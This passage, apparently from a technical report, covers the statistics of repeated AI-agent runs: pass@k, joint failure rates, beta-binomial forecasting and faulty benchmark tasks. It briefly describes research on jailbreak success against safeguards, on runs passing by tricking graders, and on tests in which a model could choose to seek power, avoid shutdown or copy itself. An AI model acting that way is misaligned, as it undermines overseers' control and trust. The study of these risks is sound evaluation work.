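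Inferring a density from that share requires a further assumption, for example that the density only rises or only falls near p = 0. Otherwise, the density could oscillate faster and faster towards p = 0 with almost no effect on the share. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that there are no such oscillations and that no items have p exactly 0. They then infer the density's shape from the size of an integral, which is a heuristic step. The share alone is enough for studying joint failure.

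A more serious difficulty is that the Tauberian theorem requires an exact limit, while a measured curve can only be close to a power law. In the invented benchmark with halving groups, the joint failure rate stays within about 2% of a pure power law for all large k. But the items' success probabilities p take only the values 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so their distribution has no density. A quarter of the items have p below 0.01, and half have p of 0.01 or less. The distribution inferred from the fitted power law would put both shares at 36%. A curve within 2% of a power law can therefore come from a distribution whose shares differ by 30% to 40% from the inferred ones.

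Evidence for a power law has to cover a wide range of k and include enough items. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* notes that the estimates at different k come from the same runs, so their errors are correlated. A hundred such points on a line are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred separate measurements. At large k, the curve also depends on very few items. On 128 problems, a joint failure rate of 5.7% corresponds to about seven problems.

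Finally, the argument assumes that runs are conditionally independent. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) includes a version of its model in which every item has the same failure probability q, but runs on an item become less and less independent. In one case, the k-th run counts as only 1/k of an independent run, so k runs count as about ln k independent runs. The probability that they all fail is then proportional to q^(ln k), which equals k^(−ln(1/q)). This is a power law even though all items are equally hard, and its exponent is 0.3 when q = 0.74.

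Levi found that the version with varied difficulty and the version with dependent runs both matched the 2024 curves well. Separate samples from a language model are independent by design, so varied difficulty is the better explanation for them. Independence is less certain when agents share servers or leave files behind. Plots of single items would not show which explanation is right if the evaluator computes them by counting subsets of runs, because that method produces a nearly exponential curve from any record of successes and failures.

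### The 1/k resolution limit

Even an exact curve up to k gives almost no information about how p varies among items with p far below 1/k. For such items, the probability of failing all k runs, (1 − p)^k, is at least 1 − kp, which is almost 1. An item with p of one in a million has a 99% chance of failing all 10,000 runs, compared with 100% for an impossible item. If such items make up 1% of the benchmark, replacing them all with impossible ones raises the joint failure rate by 0.01 percentage points.

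Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same limit from the evaluator's side. With n runs per item, items with p between 0 and 1/n are too hard to measure individually, but the evaluator can still count how many items fall in or near that range. (Their method for estimating the exponent makes use of this count.)

If 1% of the items are impossible and the success probabilities of the other 99% follow Beta(0.3, 1), the joint failure rate is about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.897 k^(−0.3).

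| Runs (k) | No impossible items | 1% impossible | Part of the joint failures due to impossible items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5% | 23.3% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 15% |
| 1 million | 1.4% | 2.4% | 42% |
| 100 million | 0.4% | 1.4% | 74% |

The impossible items account for half of the joint failures only after about 3 million runs per item, more than any evaluator is likely to run on every task. Between 100 and 10,000 runs, the curve with impossible items has an average exponent of 0.27 and looks much like a pure power law with that exponent. At 100 million runs, however, the pure power law would predict a joint failure rate of about 0.5%, well under half the true rate.

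For a fleet of moderate size, such as 1,000 copies, whether an item has p = 0 or p = 0.000001 has little effect on the joint failure rate. In the example, all 1,000 copies fail on 11.3% of items without the impossible ones and on 12.2% with them. The distinction does matter for deciding what to do next, because adding copies will eventually solve an item with p = 0.000001 but never one with p = 0.

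Levi's 2024 model allows for impossible items by multiplying pass@k by a ceiling, the highest value it can reach. If the ceiling is below 100%, the gap between pass@k and the ceiling follows a power law, while the joint failure rate levels off above zero. Levi suggests recovering the difficulty of the items by correcting the measured curve for the ceiling and then inverting its Laplace transform. But a curve measured up to a finite k does not determine the ceiling, and the inversion magnifies small errors, just as the conversion from pass@k to pass^k does.

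### Curves that bend

Some curves fall faster than any power law. In the HarmBench data, only Llama 3 8B's curve did, because attempts to get past its safeguards succeeded on every request within the available number of tries. No request had a success probability near 0, which would have slowed the decline. In general, if every item has p of at least m > 0, the joint failure rate is at most (1 − m)^k.

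A power law can also fail when p gets arbitrarily close to 0, if hard items are too rare. Decugis and colleagues prove this for densities that vanish quickly near 0, such as one proportional to e^(−c/p) for a positive constant c. The joint failure rate then comes from the product of e^(−kp), which gives more weight to hard items, and e^(−c/p), which makes them rare. The product is largest at p = √(c/k), where it equals e^(−2√(ck)). With c = 0.01, this maximum falls from 0.14 at k = 100 to 2 in a billion at k = 10,000.

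A curve can also bend the other way, falling more slowly at large k than at small k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* describes a joint failure rate with two power-law terms, where the term with the larger exponent also has a much larger coefficient. That term dominates at small k and the other dominates at large k, so a fit to small k gives the wrong exponent for large k.

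For example, suppose 95% of items have p spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives an exponent of 1, and the other 5% follow Beta(0.2, 1). The joint failure rate is 19.1% at k = 5 and 7.0% at k = 20. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.72 and predicts a joint failure rate of 0.08% for 10,000 copies. The true rate is 0.74%, about nine times as high. The 5% group starts to contribute more to the failure rate than the 95% group at about k = 44, so an evaluator with 20 runs per item would stop just before the decline slows.

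The direction of the error depends on how the curve bends. Extending the early trend makes a large fleet look safer than it is if the curve has two power-law terms, and less safe than it is if the smallest p is well above 0.

Training can produce two power-law terms. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a linear predictor that learns from noisy examples. Some items are hard because their answers vary a lot, and others because the predictor has not yet learned enough. Each cause produces its own power law, and the one with the smaller exponent dominates at large k. More training data raises the exponent for insufficient learning, so the curve steepens until that exponent exceeds the other. After that, further training lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. Levi found similar behaviour in simulations and in two tests on real data, one with image labels and one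 with school mathematics, but the model is far simpler than a language model.

### Measured exponents

Most measured exponents fall between 0.1 and 0.4. Levi's 2024 fits to several models on coding and mathematics problems gave about 0.35. Meir and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B 100 times on each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval and found an exponent of 0.34. They also found an exponent of 0.12 in existing data from a coding agent based on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, run 250 times on each of 266 software issues from SWE-bench Lite.

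Decugis and colleagues measured how the exponent changes during training. Their base model, a version of Qwen3.5, had an exponent of 0.39 on SWE-bench Verified. After reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO, a common method, the exponent was 0.34. It was 0.37 and 0.39 after training with two methods that give hard problems more weight.

The last column of the table shows the factor by which the number of copies would have to increase to halve the joint failure rate if the curve were a pure power law.

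| Model and benchmark | Source | Exponent | Copies needed to halve joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models up to 2024, coding and mathematics | Levi | about 0.35 | 7 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | Meir and colleagues | 0.34 | 8 times |
| DeepSeek coding agent, SWE-bench Lite | Meir and colleagues | 0.12 | 320 times |
| Qwen3.5 base model, SWE-bench Verified | Decugis and colleagues | 0.39 | 6 times |
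| The same model after Dr. GRPO | Decugis and colleagues | 0.34 | 8 times |

These exponents are not fully comparable, because the studies fit different quantities. Meir and colleagues fit 1 − pass@k. Schaeffer and colleagues fit −log(pass@k), and Decugis and colleagues do the same but with a small shift in k. The two quantities are nearly equal when pass@k is close to 1 but differ a lot when it is low. If pass@k rises from 10% to 50% as k grows a hundredfold, the average exponent is 0.13 for 1 − pass@k and 0.26 for −log(pass@k). The DeepSeek agent succeeded in only 14.4% of single runs, so part of the gap between 0.12 and 0.39 may come from the choice of quantity.

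The exponent of 0.12 could also reflect impossible issues. Suppose the solvable issues have an exponent of 0.3, and impossible ones make up 60% of the joint failures at the end of the measured range. The curve would also have a slope of 0.12 there, because only the other 40% of joint failures are still declining. Ten times as many runs would hardly distinguish the two explanations. The joint failure rate would fall to 76% of its former value under a pure power law and to 80% with impossible issues. With a thousand times as many runs, it would fall to 44% and 65%, respectively.

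Decugis and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.39 to 0.34 to how training changed each problem's success probability p. They work with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is close to ln p for hard problems. Training with Dr. GRPO roughly multiplied the log-odds by 1.23 and added a constant, which for a hard problem turns p into a constant times p^1.23. If the share of problems with p below x was proportional to x^b before training, it is proportional to x^(b/1.23) afterward. With b = 0.39, the new exponent is 0.32, a little below the measured 0.34. Decugis and colleagues note that a slope fitted over a finite range matches the tail exponent only in the limit of large k.

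A trained model can have a lower exponent and still fail less often at realistic values of k. Suppose a model's joint failure rate is 0.56 k^(−0.39) before training and 0.23 k^(−0.34) after. The trained model fails less often for up to about 50 million copies. Comparing only the exponents would suggest the opposite, because it ignores the constant in front, which matters more over any realistic range.

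### Joint failure and the range of k

Within the measured range, the curve gives the joint failure rate directly, and the exponent only summarises how much extra copies help. With an exponent of b, multiplying the number of copies by m multiplies the joint failure rate by m^(−b). At b = 0.12, going from 25 copies to 250 removes about a quarter of the joint failures. An exponent measured between two values of k mainly reflects items with p between the reciprocals of those values, which is about 0.4% to 10% for a fit from 10 to 250 runs.

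If an agent is rerun until it succeeds, the average number of runs needed on a random item is the sum of the joint failure rates over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This sum is infinite if the power law continues with an exponent of 1 or less, as Meir and colleagues point out for exponents below 1. In the Beta(0.3, 1) example, seven runs are enough to solve just over half of the items, but the hardest items make the average infinite. Meir and colleagues therefore recommend moving on to another item after every failure. In simulations based on the DeepSeek agent's recorded runs, this took 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve a given share of the issues, for shares between 5% and 25%.

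In the HarmBench data, where a success is a harmful act, k failures mean that the safeguards held k times, so a small exponent is good news about the most robust requests. To find out how often k copies all commit a harmful act, an evaluator would instead have to apply the theorem to the act's pass^k curve, with 1 − h in place of p, where h is again the probability of the act.

The 20 runs per task in Li and colleagues' office benchmark are too few to estimate a tail exponent, but they do give an average slope between k = 1 and k = 20: 0.65 for Kimi-K3, 0.45 for GPT-5.4, 0.16 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.12 for GPT-6 Astra. If the joint failure rate of Claude Opus 5 continued to fall at its average slope, it would go from 21% for 20 copies to 11% for 1,000. The 11% figure depends on assuming a power law, since the previous section found that the same totals are compatible with anything from about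 1 in 100,000 to 21%.

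## Predicting more runs than were observed

Twenty runs per task are too few to estimate how often 1,000 copies would all fail without assuming something about the shape of the distribution of per-item success probabilities. Most methods assume that it belongs to a family with a few parameters. The observed runs are usually enough to estimate those parameters, and the fitted distribution then gives pass@k and pass^k for every k.

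### The beta-binomial model

The usual choice is the beta family, whose density is p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β), where the beta function B(α, β) makes the density integrate to 1. The parameter α controls how many items have p near 0, and β controls how many have p near 1. A value below 1 for either parameter concentrates items near that end.

Averaging the binomial probability of c successes in n runs over this density gives the chance of c successes on a random item:

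C(n, c) · B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β).

This is the beta-binomial distribution. To fit it by maximum likelihood, an evaluator finds the α and β that maximize the product of these probabilities over all items.

Setting n = k and c = 0 gives the joint failure rate, and setting c = k gives pass^k. Both simplify to products of k fractions:

joint failure rate = β/(α+β) · (β+1)/(α+β+1) · … · (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

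pass^k = α/(α+β) · (α+1)/(α+β+1) · … · (α+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

Each fraction is the probability that the next run has the same outcome as all the earlier ones. For example, after i failures in a row, the next run fails with probability (β+i)/(α+β+i), which approaches 1 as i grows.

The variance of a beta distribution is E[p](1 − E[p]) / (α+β+1), so the correlation between two runs on the same random item is 1/(α+β+1). If α and β are both tiny, nearly every item has p close to 0 or 1 and the correlation is close to 1.

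The beta model has two parameters, so two measured numbers are enough to fit it. In an earlier example, single runs failed 10% of the time and both runs in a pair failed 5% of the time. Those numbers alone allow the joint failure rate of 20 copies to be anywhere between 0.00002% and 4.7%. Assuming a beta distribution narrows that range to a single value, 0.41%, because only the beta distribution with α = 1.125 and β = 0.125 matches both numbers.

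### A fit to Claude Opus 5

On the office tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 66.5% and failed all 20 runs on 20.9% of tasks. The beta distribution that matches both numbers has α = 0.141 and β = 0.071, which implies a correlation of 0.83. It predicts that the model passes all 20 runs on 52.6% of tasks, or 267 of the 507. The real number is 241, or 47.5%. The gap is about three standard errors, so the chance selection of tasks is unlikely to explain it. For GPT-5.4, the same procedure predicts 165 tasks, or 32.5%, and the real number is 128, or 25.2%. (The published pass^20 of 30.62% for GPT-5.4 is a plug-in estimate, which also gives some credit for tasks with a few failures.)

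A smaller benchmark would not have exposed the problem. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports results for a coding assistant of the same name, built on Claude Opus 4.6, which made five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The assistant succeeded in 62.2% of runs and failed all five on 19 tasks. A beta distribution matched to those two figures predicts five successes on 39.7 tasks, and the actual count was 39. With only 89 tasks, however, a misfit of five percentage points could be due to chance.

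The misfit for Claude Opus 5 matters because different repairs lead to different forecasts. The table shows three distributions, all with the correct pass@1.

| Item distribution | All 20 fail | All 20 succeed | Forecast: 1,000 copies all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.141, 0.071) | 20.9% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Beta(0.208, 0.105) | 17.0% | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| 16.9% impossible tasks, Beta(0.457, 0.114) for the rest | 20.9% | 47.5% | 17.6% |
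| Measured | 20.9% | 47.5% | unknown |

The third distribution matches all three measurements, but so does a distribution close to the first one if a technical fault spoiled about 0.6% of runs at random. The model would then sometimes fail one run out of 20 on a task that it can always do, which also gives 20.9% and 47.5%. The two explanations can't be distinguished using the published totals, but their forecasts for 1,000 copies differ. The forecast remains about 12% with random faults, compared with 17.6% if some tasks are impossible.

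### Extending the curve by regression

The oldest forecasting method extrapolates the pass@k curve without modeling individual items. An evaluator estimates pass@k for every k up to the number of runs, takes logarithms, fits a straight line by least squares and extends it to larger k.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that regression assumes independent points with equal errors. The errors are correlated and differ greatly in size. For one item with p = 0.1 and 20 runs, the standard deviation is 7 percentage points for the estimate of pass@1 and 33 for the estimate of pass@20. Least squares gives both estimates the same weight, even though the forecast extends the curve from its noisier end.

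In their tests, regression did badly and often predicted pass rates above 100%. The impossible rates come from their equation, which makes log(pass@k) a straight line in log k, so pass@k grows as a power of k and eventually exceeds 1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit −log(pass@k) as a falling power of k, which keeps pass@k below 1 at every k. The comparison therefore makes regression look worse than it has to, though the objections about correlated and unequal errors apply to both equations.

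### Fitting the items instead

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating the item distribution first and computing the curve from it. They divide the range of p into intervals and choose the parameters of a beta density that make the observed number of items in each interval most probable. An item with no successes counts towards the lowest interval. They use intervals because many hard items have an observed rate c/n of exactly 0, where a beta density is usually either zero or infinite, so it can't be fitted directly to the observed rates. They also add a third parameter for the largest possible p, because the weak models in their data had low success rates even on the easiest items.

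They report that this method estimates the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of regression, or equally well with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. Both results come from synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent. On real data, they compared the two methods using every available run, and the estimates roughly agreed. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not test a forecast from few runs.

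The agreement was looser for attempts to get past models' safeguards (jailbreaking) than for the mathematics problems. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this is because of how the jailbreaking data were collected. For each harmful request, the original experimenters had stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts, so the number of attempts depended on the results. Stopping at a success inflates the observed success rate. If someone runs an item with p = 0.1 until it succeeds, the observed rate, which is one divided by the number of runs, averages 0.26.

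Kazdan and colleagues criticise the intervals themselves. In their simulation of 10,000 items with p spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 100 runs per item, the interval method put too much weight near p = 0. On real benchmarks, it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, which makes a large fleet look more prone to joint failure than it is. The beta-binomial likelihood needs no intervals because it assigns a proper probability to every count, including zero successes. Kazdan and colleagues also derived a likelihood for the version with a maximum p, but found that the extra parameter did not improve predictions.

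### More runs on the hard items

At large k, joint failures come almost entirely from items with p near 0, so running every item equally often wastes runs on the easy ones. Kazdan and colleagues instead run an item with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. An item that succeeds on its first attempt is then not run again until all the others have succeeded once, and the remaining runs are split among the unsolved items.

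The paper supports this with a calculation. If an evaluator plugs observed rates into the formula for pass@k, the ideal number of runs on an item is proportional to √(p (1 − p)^(2k−1)). This expression is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 1 in 2,000 when k is 1,000. An item with that p should get about 3,000 times as many runs as one with p = 0.01. Evaluators don't know p in advance, so the rule based on success counts serves as a rough substitute.

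Choosing items by their results does not change the maximum likelihood estimates of α and β. The choice of the next item depends only on results already recorded, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't contain α or β. For the same reason, although stopping at a success biases the observed rate, a beta-binomial fit can use the jailbreaking data without correcting for early stopping, as long as the attempts were independent.

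Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, drawn from competitive programming, competition mathematics and a set of harmful requests. They hid most of the attempts, forecast pass@k for k from 10 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the full data. With a total budget of 10,000 runs, or about 78 per problem for 128 problems, their forecasts were much more accurate than those of the older methods. For some models, the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large.

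These tests changed both the forecasting method and the sampling, since the older methods spread runs evenly across items while the new one used adaptive sampling. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not isolate the benefit of adaptive sampling on the real data, so they ran simulations. In one, 64 items had p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator had 256 runs in total to forecast pass@1,000.

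| Method | Typical error, runs spread evenly | Typical error, adaptive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Interval fit | 17 points | 5 points |

The typical error is the square root of the published mean squared error. Adaptive sampling helped both methods, but the choice of fit mattered more. The beta-binomial model also had an advantage because an even spread is a beta distribution with α = β = 1. Adaptive sampling helps most when a few items are much harder than the rest. When most items are hard, it allocates runs almost as evenly as the ordinary method does.

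### Allowing for impossible items

A beta distribution has no items with p exactly 0. If some items are impossible, the fitted distribution represents them with very small values of p, so it predicts that enough runs will solve them. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the items had p = 0.3 and half were impossible. When runs were spread evenly across items, their forecast of pass@1,000 was too high, because a few failures aren't enough to distinguish a hard item from an impossible one.

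An evaluator can add a separate share of items with p = 0, which statisticians call zero inflation. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues study such models on three programming benchmarks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. They use empirical Bayes, which fits a distribution of p to all items and then updates it for each item using that item's results. Zero inflation was especially informative in a setting where many items had p at or near 0.

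If success probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, an item with c successes in n runs has the updated distribution Beta(α + c, β + n − c). Under the first fit to Claude Opus 5, a task that the model failed in all 20 runs has a 0.7% chance of success on the next run, and 43% of such tasks would yield at least one success in 980 further runs. Under the fit that includes impossible tasks, that share falls to about 16%. Verine and colleagues also use their statistical models to judge when more sampling is likely to help, and for these tasks that judgement depends heavily on whether the statistical model includes impossible tasks.

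### Mixtures of beta distributions

A single beta distribution has only one exponent at each end, so it can't describe a benchmark that combines, for example, a broad range of ordinary tasks with a small group of very hard ones. Tironi and colleagues therefore allow a weighted mixture of up to four beta distributions. The joint failure rate of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' rates, so the closed formulas still apply. They choose the number of components using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters.

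Their test covers 104 groups, each pairing one model with one benchmark, with 80 recorded runs per task. They used the method to forecast scores at k = 60 from five runs per task, then compared the forecasts with direct estimates from all 80 runs. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, for the method and for the plug-in estimate, which uses the observed rate c/n as p.

| Benchmarks | Tasks per group | pass@60: mixture | pass@60: plug-in | pass^60: mixture | pass^60: plug-in |
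|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 80 groups | 30 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 5.8 | 17.0 |
| More competition mathematics, 20 groups | 30 to 53 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 23.4 |
| Graduate-level questions, 4 groups | 3,600 | 1.6 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 14.5 |

The errors for pass@60 are also the errors in the joint failure rate of 60 copies. They are by far the smallest on the graduate-level questions. That dataset has many more tasks per group, but its questions and set of models also differ from the others.

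Despite its name, the method rarely used a mixture. The criterion selected a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits, including every fit to the graduate-level questions with five runs per task. Fitting more components requires more runs, because a mixture of H components has 3H − 1 parameters and n runs determine only n moments. Five runs can therefore support at most two components. With 3,600 tasks and at least 35 runs on each, the criterion selected two or more components three times out of four.

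For k up to the number of runs per task, counting subsets was more accurate than the fitted model on all three collections. On the 80 mathematics groups, the average error in pass@k was 0.9 points for counting and 1.7 for the model. Once there were 60 runs per task, even the plug-in estimate became more accurate than the model for pass@60 on both mathematics collections. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend counting subsets for k up to the number of runs and using the fitted model only for larger k.

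They also give confidence intervals. For 20 models on a competition with 30 problems, five runs per problem produced 95% intervals for pass@60 that were 25 points wide on average. Every interval for pass@60 and two other scores contained the estimate from 80 runs. This test is easier to pass than it seems, because the intervals allow for error from the chance selection of the 30 problems, and the comparison has no such error when the 80-run estimates use the same problems.

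The model assumes conditional independence, but for agents the variation between runs may have other sources. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* starts from a model in which an agent's ability and a task's difficulty determine the chance of success. On a mathematics competition and a tool-use benchmark, results varied more than binomial sampling with those chances would predict, and a beta-binomial version fitted markedly better. The extra variation may arise because agents have individual strengths on particular tasks, or because runs on the same task influence one another. A beta-binomial model fits success counts equally well in either case, so a good fit is not evidence that runs are independent.

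### When the assumed shape is wrong

The tests by Tironi and colleagues stop at k = 80 and those by Kazdan and colleagues at k = 1,000. They also measure error in pass@k, which can be small even when the relative error in the joint failure rate is large. If the true pass@k is 99.0% and the forecast is 99.9%, the error is less than one percentage point, but the forecast joint failure rate is a tenth of the true one. A low average error at moderate k is therefore good evidence about how many tasks a few dozen or a few hundred copies can solve, but much weaker evidence about how often every copy in a very large fleet fails.

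More runs do not necessarily correct the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues prove that if every item has p strictly between 0 and 1, their fit approaches the beta distribution under which the items' true success probabilities are most likely as the number of runs grows. This distribution has the same averages of ln p and ln(1 − p) as the real items. Every item counts towards those averages, so the ordinary items can determine the shape of the fitted tail.

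The fitted tail exponent can be wrong even with unlimited items and unlimited runs on each. In the population from the previous section, 95% of items are spread evenly over p and 5% follow Beta(0.2, 1). The fit approaches Beta(0.77, 0.88), which has a tail exponent of 0.77, while the true one is 0.2.

| Copies | True joint failure rate | Limit of the beta fit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.74% | 0.07% |

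The fit is slightly pessimistic for 20 copies and too optimistic by a factor of 11 for 10,000 copies. An evaluator who checked it against 20 runs per item would see an error of one point. A two-component mixture could represent this population exactly, but the evaluator would need enough runs and items to detect the second component, which makes up 5% of the items.

Kazdan and colleagues point out that 10,000 runs per problem are too few to measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, which limits how far anyone can test such forecasts. They also suggest that a developer with far more runs might do better by fitting a power law directly, since the power law appears only at large k.

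### Forecasting rare harmful behaviour

The methods so far extrapolate towards p = 0, where copies fail together because a task is too hard for them. Joint harmful action depends instead on queries for which the probability h of a harmful run is near 1. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls h the elicitation probability of a query, and studies the largest values of h that a developer should expect among many more queries than were tested.

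Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and none of them has a high h. A deployment may involve 100,000 queries from the same source, and the worst of these will probably be worse than anything in the test. The aim is to estimate the level of h that only one query in 100,000 exceeds. Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps:

1. Convert each h to a score, −ln(−ln h), which rises without limit as h approaches 1.
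2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and for each one record the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share as a function of the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. The theory doesn't determine which type applies to language models. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by a heuristic analogy with the scaling laws of model training, and rely mainly on how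 accurate the forecasts turn out to be.

For example, suppose the top 1% of queries begins at h = 10^(−6) and the top 0.1% at h = 10^(−4). The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln h by the same factor, here 4/6. The exponent therefore rises from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 and −1.78. The worst query in 100,000 should have an h of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, although only one test query in a thousand reached 0.01%.

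### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues computed the probability that each of several Anthropic models from 2024 would give a particular harmful answer to a query. They calculated this from the tested model's probabilities for each word fragment in the answer, which let them measure values far too small to detect by repeated runs. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

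For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries, a method they call log-normal. The first two rows of the table cover the dangerous topics, and the third covers misaligned actions, described below. The factors are the published average errors, converted from log10 units.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail, typical factor of error | Log-normal, typical factor of error |
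|---|---|---|
| Highest h, dangerous topics | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries with h above a threshold, dangerous topics | 6 | 4,500 |
| Share of system prompts with h above one half, misaligned actions | 11 | 12,500 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest h were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error is much larger than these rates suggest, so some forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude.

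Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest h in 34% of forecasts and the log-normal method in 72%. As with the beta fit, all the test queries influence the log-normal method's tail, including thousands of harmless ones that provide little information about the worst ones. Using only the ten highest scores avoids this but makes the forecast sensitive to which high-scoring queries happened to be in the test.

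Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt a model to a role such as medical or sales assistant. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. When no tested prompt gave the harmful option a probability above one half, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. Across all individual questions, their forecasts were too low 24% of the time. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

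### From the worst situation to the whole fleet

A forecast of the highest h helps predict how often several copies will all commit the harmful act. If ten copies meet the worst situation in a deployment, they all commit the act about once in a thousand times when h = 0.5 there, and 90% of the time when h = 0.99.

An evaluator can estimate E[h^k], the rate over all situations, from the forecast share of situations with h above a threshold τ. The rate is at most that share plus τ^k, because each situation below the threshold contributes at most τ^k. With τ = 0.9 and 100 copies, the rate at which all the copies act can exceed the share of situations with h above 0.9 by at most about 0.003 percentage points.

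The Gumbel-tail line also implies a formula for E[h^k]. If the line has slope −g, the share of situations in which −ln h is below x equals C x^g for some constant C. This is the same power-law form as the hard-item tail, now at the other end of the distribution. Since h^k equals e^(−kx) with x = −ln h, the earlier derivation gives

E[h^k] ≈ C Γ(g + 1) k^(−g).

In the example above, g is about 5.7. A single copy would act harmfully on about one in a million random queries, and ten copies would all do so on about 3 in a trillion. The second figure depends mostly on queries with h around one half, which the line predicts to be rarer than one in a billion. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on at most 100,000 queries per topic, so their tests don't support extrapolating that far. Forecasts of joint action are more reliable when the test already includes some situations with a high h.

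The method assumes that the tested queries come from the same source as the deployed ones, and that people don't adapt their queries to the model's responses. It also requires accurate values of h. Jones and colleagues could usually compute these from the model's own probabilities, but for an agent that takes many steps, the evaluator has to estimate h by running the agent repeatedly in each situation. Even 20 harmful runs out of 20 are compatible with h = 0.86 at 95% confidence. At that value, 100 copies would all act harmfully less than once in a million times, whereas at h = 1 they always would.

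## When a measured distribution describes deployed copies

A benchmark's joint failure rate describes runs that an evaluator set up and graded. Applying it to deployed copies takes four premises:

- The grader is right about which runs succeed.
- Once the item is fixed, the copies succeed or fail independently.
- Each kind of item is as common in the benchmark as in real use.
- The deployed copies have the same model and settings as the tested agent.

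Each premise is known to fail in some cases. The estimated joint failure rate can then be wrong by a large factor, even if the pass@1 estimate is nearly right.

### Items that no run can pass

An item with no successes may be too hard for the agent or impossible to solve, the grader may reject correct work, or the test system may crash on every run. All of these look like p = 0 in the success counts.

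Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, tried to tell these causes apart using records from building a new version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The records cover 639 tasks and more than 21,000 ordinary attempts by agents. On 125 of the tasks, every ordinary attempt failed. For each of these, the researchers checked whether the task author's reference solution passed, how often the test system had failed, and whether a run could pass by tricking the grader.

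| Result of the check | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reference solution passed, no fault found | 78 |
| Reference solution failed | 14 |
| System failures caused at least half of the failed attempts | 8 |
| A run could pass only by tricking the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

At least 21% of the never-passed tasks therefore had a known fault. On one of them, all 18 attempts ended in a system failure before the agent had done any substantial work. The 78 tasks in the first row may also have faults. For 53 of them, the records contain only one run of the reference solution, and a grader that accepts one correct solution may still reject others. However, the records include candidate tasks that reviewers turned down, so a finished benchmark may have a smaller share of faulty tasks.

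Finished benchmarks do have such faults, though. Three engineers reviewed each of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a correct repair that uses a different function name fails.

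The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no run could pass them, the joint failure rate would never fall below 16%, however many copies tried.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) were repaired or removed. Not all of these were unsolvable; some had instructions that gave away part of the solution.

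Repairing an item can greatly raise its success probability. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On five of them, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50% once the grader accepted valid solutions. The ranking of 19 agents by accuracy changed little, so the problem had been hardly visible from the leaderboard.

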